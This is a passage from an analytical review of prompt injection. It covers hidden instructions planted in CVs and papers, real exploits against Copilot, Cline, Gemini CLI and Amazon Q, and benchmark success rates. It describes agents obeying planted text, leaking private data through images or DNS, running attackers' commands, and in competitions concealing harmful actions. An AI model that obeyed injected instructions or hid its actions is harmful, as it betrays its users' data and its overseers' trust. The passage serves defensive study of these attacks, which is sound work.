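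A third benchmark has more dramatic results, but they are weak evidence about real screeners. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that planted text manipulated an undefended screener in every case and a defended one in none. Barach wrote the screener as a simple program that obeys any instruction outside a marked data block, so both figures follow largely from its rules. Barach's definition of success is more useful, because it counts an attack only if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, the verdict moves up to the top one, or the screener clearly obeys the planted text.

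### Whether the text reaches the model, and then a person

Both experiments on real models put the planted text directly into the model's input. A hiring system first has to extract the text from the PDF. White text generally survives extraction because its colour is only formatting. The hireEZ detectors depend on the resulting difference between the extracted text and the visible page.

Many systems then sort the extracted text into fields such as skills, education and work history. Zhang and colleagues suspect that instructions get lost at this step because a command to hire someone fits none of the fields. A hidden skill does fit, which would explain why applicants prefer keywords. They didn't test the idea, and they chose not to try attacks on live screening systems.

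The hiring platform hackajob reports in *Whitefonting in CVs* (2025) that it tested its own system by uploading real CVs with hidden text, and that neither the hidden skills nor the hidden instructions reached the candidate's profile or affected its models. It gives no sample size and has an obvious interest in this result. ManpowerGroup admits that it discovers some hidden prompts only after they have passed its checks. It hasn't published how those applicants fared.

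Recruiters tend to dismiss hidden instructions for a different reason. In *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025), the recruiter Mike Peditto argues that very few companies paste a CV into ChatGPT and ask for an opinion, and that a person reads the CV before offering an interview anyway. Extracting the text from a CV can also turn white text black, which reveals the hidden instructions to the recruiter, and Peditto reports that recruiters almost always drop such candidates. These points are reasonable for CVs that reach a recruiter. They are less reassuring for an applicant who ranks lower because of someone else's hidden text, since the recruiter may never open that applicant's CV.

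The models in these tests were often easy to sway, but it isn't known how often that changes who gets an interview. To find out, researchers would need to send matched CVs, with and without hidden text, through working hiring systems and follow each one to a decision.

### Hidden requests in research papers

In June 2025, readers found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in several preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 of these preprints. Ten contained only an instruction to give a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three had a longer outline of strengths for the model to praise.

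A hidden instruction works only if it changes what the model would have written without it. *Publish to Perish* (2025) includes a small test of one of the real hidden prompts. The model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses. It wrote a positive review with a very high rating, but it did the same without the prompt. An author who tried this on a chatbot and saw only the review written with the prompt would have concluded that the prompt worked.

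The same problem affects larger experiments. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) added tiny white text to the conclusions of papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected. Even the unaltered papers scored above the borderline for acceptance. The researchers think the papers' writers may have improved them before posting them online, but lenient AI reviewers would produce the same pattern. Either way, a hidden request has less room to raise the score.

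One of the review systems the researchers tested usually cuts off the end of a long paper. The planted text might never have reached the model, so they added it directly to that system's input. This was a sensible way to test the model, but someone submitting a paper can't do this, and on the real system the model would never have received the planted text in many attempts.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding from experiments on real review data, with human reviews for comparison, that the risk of manipulation is high. This conclusion applies to reviews that a model writes on its own. For a hidden request to affect a conference's decision, a reviewer must also give the paper to a model and submit roughly what it produces, and the decision-makers must give that review some weight. Nobody has shown that any of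 the 18 preprints gained an acceptance this way.

### Conferences that plant the instructions themselves

The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, themselves hid instructions in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who gave the paper to a chatbot. Each reviewer worked under one of two rules in ICML's *LLM Policy*. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing, and Policy B allowed limited use, such as for help understanding the paper. The organisers acted only against reviewers under Policy A, all of whom had chosen it or said they would accept it.

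*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), a post on the conference's blog, describes the procedure. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added a hidden instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked that the reviewer wasn't merely pointing out the hidden text.

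The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. The rate was higher among reviewers who had promised not to use a model, because the total includes reviews under Policy B, which didn't require that promise. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the 398 people reviewing on behalf of those papers' authors had broken the rule.

The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review by coincidence at 1 in 10,000 for the entire conference. That figure doesn't measure how many violations the method missed. Reviewers could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the model's text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

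In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed ICML's hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of 1.6% for instructions found on web pages. The models were doing different tasks in the two cases, but the instructions also differed. Most of the web instructions told the model to stop what it was doing, whereas ICML's told it to include two phrases in a review it was already writing.

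The result doesn't directly show that authors can get a better score this way, since a model might add a harmless phrase and still refuse to change its verdict. But it does make it hard to argue that current models generally ignore hidden text in papers. The count of flagged reviews also gives a rough idea of how often an author's hidden instruction could reach a model. If 1% of reviews come from someone who pastes in the paper and copies out the answer, a paper with four reviews has about a 4% chance of getting at least one. The true figure is probably higher, because the trap was easy to avoid.

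NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist who thinks the practice treats reviewers as suspects. Auer saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word file, and at first rejected the paper, believing its authors had planted the text. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise individual papers, but reviewers who don't ask may still blame the authors.

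## Which injections have worked against real products?

Since early 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger's email, web page or bug report can make named commercial assistants leak private data or run the stranger's code. But nobody has confirmed a victim of the instructions planted on public web pages.

Most of these cases are demonstrations in which a researcher got the attack to work, reported it to the vendor and published an account after the vendor fixed it. Confirmed harm to other people is much rarer, and the clearest example is the compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026.

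### Six cases compared

Two of the six cases in the table below concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Ravia (2025) describes the first, a flaw that Ravia's team at Aim Labs found, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The same team disclosed three more flaws on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak, which Faisal (2026) covers in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. A third case, CoSnitch, affected the consumer version of Copilot. The security company Varonis reported it to Microsoft, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

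Two other cases took place on GitHub, a site where developers share code and outsiders can report a problem by opening an "issue". One is the Cline case. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes the other, in which Rein Daelman of Aikido Security attacked the repository of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. In the last case, an attack on users of Amazon's coding assistant failed. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledged the attempt in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

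| Case | Who could write the text | What made the agent read it | Data or powers within reach | How the effect got out | Harm | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anyone who could email the victim | The user asked a question and Copilot retrieved the email | The user's mail, files and Teams chats | An image that the browser loaded by itself | Demonstrated; no known victims | Patch in May 2025 |
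| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anyone who could email the victim | The same | The same, plus creating files and running code | An image, a generated document or the code tool | Demonstrated; no known victims | Patches in September and November 2026 |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Anyone with a web page | The user asked for a summary of the page | Copilot's lasting memory of the user | Planted directives stayed in memory and could steer later answers | Demonstrated | Patch in August 2026 |
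| Gemini CLI repository | Anyone who could open an issue | An automated workflow gave the issue to the agent | Shell commands, an API key and access tokens | Commands that leaked the credentials | Demonstrated | Patch within four days |
| Cline | Anyone with a GitHub account | Every new issue started the agent | Shell commands and a cache shared with the release process | A stolen publishing token, then an altered package | Confirmed: about 4,000 downloads | Removed the agent, replaced credentials, changed how it publishes |
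| Amazon Q extension | Someone who got hold of an overly powerful GitHub token | Nothing, because the call to the agent failed | Amazon's command-line agent on developers' machines | It didn't | Altered code reached users but did nothing | Replaced the token, removed the code, released a new version |

### Cline: from an issue title to an altered release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to their GitHub repository to sort incoming issues. Whenever someone opened an issue, the harness started Claude, put the issue's title into its prompt and gave it tools, including a shell, which can run almost any command on the machine.

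Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the developers let the agent read the repository's code and write on issues, but not change the code. But the agent's workflow shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the workflow that published a test version every night. Anyone who got the agent to run their code could leave altered files in the cache. The publishing workflow would then load those files while holding the tokens, in effect the passwords, for releasing Cline. Those tokens worked for the regular version as well as the nightly one.

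The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026). He tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt. That rate is far above the 1.6% of runs in which models obeyed text from web pages, even though Opus 4.5 was one of the strongest models available at the time. The two tests differ in many ways, one of which is that Khan's text, like ICML's hidden instruction, asked for an extra step within the job the model was already doing.

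Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach someone there, and published the finding on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of publication, 39 days after the private report.

By then someone else had probably used the flaw. Cline's nightly release had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February, with a symptom Khan recognised from a tool Khan had published for attacking such caches. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry developers use to install JavaScript packages, and the exposed token still worked.

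On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline took about eight hours to replace the package and revoke the right token.

About 4,000 downloads took place in those hours, according to an account that LWN quoted under the heading *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of affected people is probably lower than the heading suggests, because an automated build system can download the same package many times. Some people were still affected. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

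Cline stresses that the payload was benign and that its code editor extensions were never affected. Still, the people who installed the package had not agreed to give an agent full access to their systems. The attacker could also have done far worse with the same token. Khan had warned of an attack through the editor extension, which had five million installations.

The evidence is weakest for the first step. The altered package and the stolen token are facts, but Khan says it is unclear whether the thief got in through the issue-sorting agent, which Khan considers the most obvious route. Public archives of GitHub activity support that route. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists several test issues opened and closed by an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation. Their numbers fall between 8905 and 8990, so there were at most 86, and probably far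 fewer because other people's issues used the same sequence. The attacker may have needed several tries to get the injection to work, or may have been testing the later steps. An update quoted in the AI Incident Database makes clear that Khan does not own that account and tested only on the copy.

Cline removed the agent, stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache, replaced its credentials and added a way to publish to npm without a stored token. None of these changes made the model harder to fool, but any one of the first three, done properly and in time, would probably have prevented the altered release, even if the model had obeyed every instruction in an issue title.

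A faster response was possible. Daelman's planted issue made the agent in Google's Gemini CLI repository leak its credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days. Aikido published the general pattern in December 2025, the same month Cline's developers set up an agent that matched it.

### Why Copilot kept leaking

When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant material to the model's context. An outsider can't use a company's Copilot, but can send an email that Copilot will later retrieve. In EchoLeak, the email led Copilot to pick out sensitive data from its context and put it in the address of an image. The user's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

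Security people call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack still requires the victim to ask Copilot something and Copilot to retrieve the email in response. Ravia's team found a way to make the email turn up for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

The attack got past four defenses in Copilot. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections before they reached the model, removed external links from answers, limited which sites the page could load images from, and had Copilot cite the documents it drew on. Ravia thinks the email was inherently hard to detect because it could pass for ordinary instructions to an employee.

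Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair. According to Ravia, the earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or could steal only a narrow range of data, whereas EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context.

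ReLeak began the same way, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question, but it used three new ways to get data out. In the first, Microsoft's own Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the data. In the second, Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. The third used Copilot's tool for running Python code, which was supposed to have no network access. The second and third depended on features that make Copilot more useful: writing files and running code. According to Faisal, Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three, and the people who found ReLeak complained that "too little progress has been made."

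Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used to get data out, but Copilot could still treat a stranger's email as an instruction, so the same team only had to find another route.

These repairs also took time. The dates for EchoLeak come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the dates for Reprompt, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, come from The Next Web.

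| Flaw | Version of Copilot | Reported to Microsoft | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Consumer | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

Together, these dates mean that from August 2025 to mid-November 2026, Microsoft always knew of at least one unfixed flaw of this kind in some version of Copilot. No single customer faced all of them, and the flaws were not public before they were fixed. But an attacker who found one independently would have had months to use it.

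In June 2026, Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, described another attack chain against the enterprise version of Copilot. With one click from the victim, it could steal emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. According to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), Copilot is a tempting target because it works as a new interface to everything an organisation stores.

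### What the successes have in common

An agent that can read private data, takes in text from untrusted people, and can send information out can leak the data to whoever wrote the text. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". EchoLeak, ReLeak and the Gemini CLI case meet all three conditions.

Two disclosures from the second half of 2026 describe attacks that could extract data from real products. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack on Rovo, the assistant for Atlassian's workplace software, after which the attacker's logs contained the victim's Jira tickets and Confluence documents. The attack bypassed the setting that organisations use to control Rovo's web search, which an administrator might well have relied on to stop data from leaving. In September, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI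 Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers could have extracted customer records from Salesforce's agents through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, which few people would think of as a way for an agent to communicate.

Cline and CoSnitch fit the trifecta less well. The agent at Cline could run code next to a process that held the tokens the attacker wanted, but it did not hold them itself. In CoSnitch, a web page could write directives into Copilot's memory. These survived a change of password or device and could do harm by distorting later answers, even if no data was sent out.

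A slightly broader version covers all five successes in the table:

- An outsider can write text that the agent will read in the course of normal work.
- The agent has access to data or powers that the outsider lacks.
- The agent can use them to produce an effect the outsider wants, inside or outside the system.
- No person has to approve the decisive step.

The last condition is less obvious than the others, since many agents do ask for approval. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, another security company, demonstrated an attack using a malicious agent add-on that posed as a source of random facts. The add-on changed how the agent used a WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker. According to SmarterArticles, approval prompts didn't help because the user had already approved the tool and the outgoing message looked ordinary.

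Successful injections don't require a careless user. In the two email attacks on Copilot, the victims did nothing unusual, and Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. Injections don't require a weak model either, since Opus 4.5 complied readily in Khan's tests.

However, these four conditions are a weak predictor of which injections succeed, because almost every email assistant and many coding agents meet them. If the conditions were sufficient, confirmed thefts should be common by now, unless most go unnoticed. They are better understood as necessary for an injection to do much harm. Whether an attempt succeeds when all four hold depends on the model, the injected text and the safeguards, and these case reports contain little about that.

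### Amazon Q: a failure with an ordinary cause

In July 2025 an attacker got hold of a GitHub token that Amazon had given more permissions than it needed, and used it to add code to the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which went out to users. The code was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent on the user's machine with a planted prompt.

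The prompt never reached a model. AWS found that the code contained a syntax error and concluded that it had changed nothing in any customer's environment. According to the public vulnerability entry, which Spain's cybersecurity institute reproduces as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code started when the user opened the editor, but the error stopped it from successfully calling the agent.

This failure counts as a non-encounter because the injection never reached a model. The case therefore doesn't show whether Amazon's agent would have refused to harm its users or obeyed.

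In October 2025, AWS responded to a security blog that had described prompt injections against the same assistant. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the injections required an open chat session and a user who had the agent read a malicious file. The agent could then run certain commands without asking for confirmation. Planted text could therefore work once it reached the assistant, so the July attack probably failed because of the attacker's typing error and not because of anything Amazon had built.

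The failure fits the pattern of four conditions. An outsider had managed to write text intended for the agent, and the agent was running on developers' own computers, but it never read the text, so the first condition didn't hold. This is weak support, since almost any theory of prompt injection predicts that a model will not obey text it never receives. An attempt that met all four conditions without getting the model to comply would be a harder test. There must be many such attempts, because every researcher who looks for these flaws has failed attempts, but people rarely write them up.

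The Amazon case is also a borderline prompt injection, because the attacker could already ship code to developers' machines before the planted prompt took effect. That code could have done damage directly, but the attacker chose to go through an AI agent. At Cline, by contrast, the injection was probably how the attacker got in.

Another case often listed as an injection falls outside the definition. In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that any extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's email and documents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents it alongside other attacks on agents as a sign of a common flaw. But the malicious extension faked a mouse click to start one of the agent's nine built-in tasks, rather than planting instructions, and the agent didn't check whether a person had clicked. The result for the victim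 would be similar to that of an injection, and worse for users who had let the agent act without asking. The repair is different, though, because a program can check where a click came from but can't reliably check whether a sentence is an instruction.

### Why write-ups show possibility and not frequency

Researchers publish the attacks that worked. Ravia doesn't say how many attempts EchoLeak took before an email succeeded, and the account would look much the same whether it took one or five hundred. Khan comes closest to giving a success rate, reporting that the attack worked in every test, but doesn't say how many tests there were.

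Without the number of tests, "every attempt" supports the claim that the attack worked often, but not that it worked nearly always. If Khan ran five independent tests, an attack with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty, because 0.55^5 is roughly 0.05. With 20 tests, an attack would need a true success rate of about 86% to have the same chance of succeeding every time.

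Researchers' choice of products also skews the published record. They prefer widely used products, where a finding earns more attention, and they return to products they know. Ravia's team found both EchoLeak and ReLeak, and Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Copilot's list of flaws is long partly because two capable teams have kept testing it. A product with no published flaws may be safer, or researchers may not have tested it.

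Severity scores measure what a flaw would allow, not how often an attack succeeds or whether anyone has tried it. EchoLeak scores 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, although Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited it. The code in the Amazon Q extension, which did reach users, scores 5.1 on the current version of the scale.

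In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the flaw they studied the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. The phrase "real-world" can mislead, because although the system and the flaw were real, the only known attackers were the people who reported it.

The published cases probably overstate how easily an average attempt succeeds, but they may well understate how many attacks have done harm. A criminal who reads someone's mail through an assistant has no reason to publish, and the victim may never find out. EchoLeak, for example, could keep Copilot from citing the malicious email. A report of no known victims is stronger evidence when it comes from a vendor that can search its own logs than from an outside researcher. But Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak without explaining how Microsoft checked, and for ReLeak the statement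 comes from the finders. Cline's case became public because the attacker altered a package that thousands of people could inspect. If the attacker had only read data, the public might have learned only that a researcher's emails had gone unanswered.

The security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Barracuda, has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for people. Criminals are now using the channel that EchoLeak and ReLeak used. These detections count attempts, so they don't measure how often assistants follow the hidden instructions.

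## Why do measured success rates range from under 1% to over 90%?

Benchmarks count failed attempts, which incident write-ups do not. But benchmark results vary widely, even for the same model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates from 3.8% to 68.8% for GPT-4o, tested without any defence on four public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ASR for undefended GPT-4o |
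|---|---|
| InjecAgent, "enhanced" attacks | 3.8% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% |
| τ-bench, with data-theft attacks added | 56.1% |
| AgentDojo | 57.7% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences come from the wording of the attacks, the agent's task and tools, and the rule for scoring a success. Tests by different groups also vary in how much the attackers know and how many times they can try.

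### What the early benchmarks measured

InjecAgent and AgentDojo both date from 2024. InjecAgent gives the model a prepared tool result containing an injection and tests whether the model then makes the attacker's tool call, which would either harm the user directly or steal data. The tool results are fixed, and InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do the user's task.

AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, is closer to real use because the agent carries out a whole task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations. The injections appear where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. When the agent finishes, a program checks the state of the environment, for example whether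 money has moved. AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can achieve each attacker's goal when a user asks for it, because an agent that can't do the task could otherwise appear to have resisted the attack.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using InjecAgent because it doesn't measure usefulness and its attacks are increasingly obsolete. Its "enhanced" attacks worked less often than the basic ones, probably because they look too malicious. Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw. It added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen it, and counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the measured vulnerability came from the benchmark itself.

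They would keep a corrected version of AgentDojo. Some of the original's injections overwrote information that the user's task depended on, such as the amount of a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Researchers still use and extend AgentDojo. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises current benchmarks more generally for yes-or-no scoring and for fixed tasks that an attacker can beat with ready-made templates.

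Even a success rate of zero can be misleading. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in AgentDojo under the default system prompt. The agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail, so the researchers switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

A defence can also cut attack success to zero by making the agent nearly useless. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added an injection detector on τ-bench, attack success fell from 56.1% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell, from 51.7% to 6.9%.

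### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, used human attackers instead of a fixed list of attacks. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, with help from AI developers and from government institutes in the UK and the US. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

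In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found the harmful action and a language model gave the agent's final answer a high enough grade for concealing it. AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP, a benchmark for computer-use agents, don't require concealment.

Participants broke every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the concealment rule, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions met the rule, so it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

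Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against tool-use agents, 3.13% against computer-use agents and 2.51% against coding agents. The coding scenarios came from real transcripts, while the tool-use scenarios relied more on simulation. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the examples in the models' safety training. Participants broke Opus 4.5, however, more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). The computer-use rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2%.

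These averages have small margins of error, with a 95% confidence interval for tool use of 4.68% to 4.96%. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. A different 50 people might have produced rates well outside that interval.

The researchers also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. The most successful strategy, at 4.3%, was faked reasoning, in which the planted text imitates the agent's own thoughts. Requests to suspend critical or safety-minded thinking succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promises of reward or threats of punishment 4.0%. Most other strategies succeeded between 3% and 4% of the time, and a few, such as switching languages, about 2%.

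The choice of strategy therefore seems to have mattered much less than the choice of model, since the models' rates differ 17-fold. But this comparison somewhat understates the effect of strategy, because an attempt that combines four strategies adds the same result to all four rates, which makes them more similar.

Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its attack success rate. Models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, tended to be harder to attack (r = −0.31), but the correlation wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3). With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the competition could easily have missed a moderate link.

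*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a summary for Gray Swan, puts the finding under the heading "Smarter ≠ safer". This is fair if it means that capability doesn't guarantee safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. That doesn't mean capability and safety are unrelated. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest model, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

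### One competition, several rates

Arena participants saw how the agent responded to each attempt, or chat, before choosing which attacks to submit for judging, so the same competition can produce several correct success rates.

| What the rate counts | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 8,648 | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 8,648 | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Scenarios in which anyone broke Opus 4.5 | 13 | 37 | 35% |
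| Scenarios in which anyone broke Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 37 | 100% |

The success rate for submissions is four times the rate for chats because participants rarely submitted an attack that had visibly failed. The submission rate measures how often attackers were right to think an attack had worked, while the chat rate includes every half-finished idea someone tried.

The last two rows explain much of the range in published rates, from under 1% to over 90%. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 35% of scenarios, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in every scenario. Both measures are accurate, so a developer who wants a reassuring figure can quote the rate per attempt, and a security company that wants an alarming one can quote the rate per scenario.

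Measuring success per attempt is better when an operator expects one planted text from a stranger who will never learn what happened. If the attacker is persistent, measuring it per scenario is better, because the attacker needs only one success and can discard the failures.

Counting successes can also mislead. Dziemian reports that participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a successful attack with a few words changed counted again. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. The steady rate could therefore come from a small number of weaknesses.

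### Rerunning attacks that have already worked

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models, plus two that had not taken part. Because this set excluded attacks that had never worked on any model, the success rates were much higher than in the competition. They ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% to 45%.

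Success rates depend heavily on which attacks are in the set. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The set contained 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL and only 44 that had broken Opus 4.5, because successful attacks on Opus were scarce. A set with an equal number of successful attacks from each model would have produced higher rates for most models.

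The set also included the attacks that had already succeeded against each model. At least half of those that had broken a Claude model worked on it again, which for Opus 4.5 means at least 22 of 44. About 67 attacks succeeded on Opus 4.5 in the rerun, so roughly a third or more of them had beaten it before. At most 1.7% of the attacks first used on other models transferred to Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues think transfer is so lopsided because an attack must exploit a more fundamental weakness to beat a strong model, while weak models also fall to simpler tricks. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, Dziemian concludes that someone who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything.

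This is plausible, but the way people competed may have exaggerated the effect. Participants could watch an attack work on one model and then adapt it for another. Some of the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 may have been adapted from attacks that had already succeeded on weaker models, which would explain why they worked on those models too.

In the reruns, many attacks failed even against the model on which they had originally succeeded. Models don't respond identically each time, and the competition usually tested each attack only once, so some of the 8,648 successes were partly luck, and some of the failures must have been bad luck.

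### What a hundred tries add

Before the Arena, Gray Swan ran a similar competition and turned the results into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested 19 models against 4,700 selected attacks covering 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Most models broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 tries.

Anthropic used ART results when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If tries were independent, the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would predict the later figures from the first:

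1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 0.38, or 38% after ten tries

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99, or 99% after a hundred tries

The prediction is close for ten tries but far too high for a hundred. The same is true for two competing models, whose figures Willison reproduces from Anthropic's announcement.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 10 tries, if independent | 100 tries | 100 tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
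| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | nearly 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | nearly 100% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In a benchmark with two scenarios, one where every attack works and one where none does, the average success rate would be 50% after one try. It would still be 50% after a thousand tries, although the formula predicts nearly 100%. Whenever difficulty varies, applying the formula to an average rate overestimates the success rate over repeated tries.

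A slightly less extreme split fits the Opus 4.5 figures very well. If attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each try has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%, the overall success rates would be 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. This doesn't prove 37% of the scenarios are safe, since other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too. The same kind of split fits Gemini 3 Pro poorly. It predicts 71% after ten tries, but the measured rate was 60.7%, so the difficulty of its scenarios probably varies more gradually.

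Tries can also be correlated because the attacks resemble one another. If a model has learned to recognise one trick, other versions of it will probably fail too. The published averages can't separate this effect from differences in difficulty, but both make a hundred tries less likely to produce at least one success than a hundred independent tries would be.

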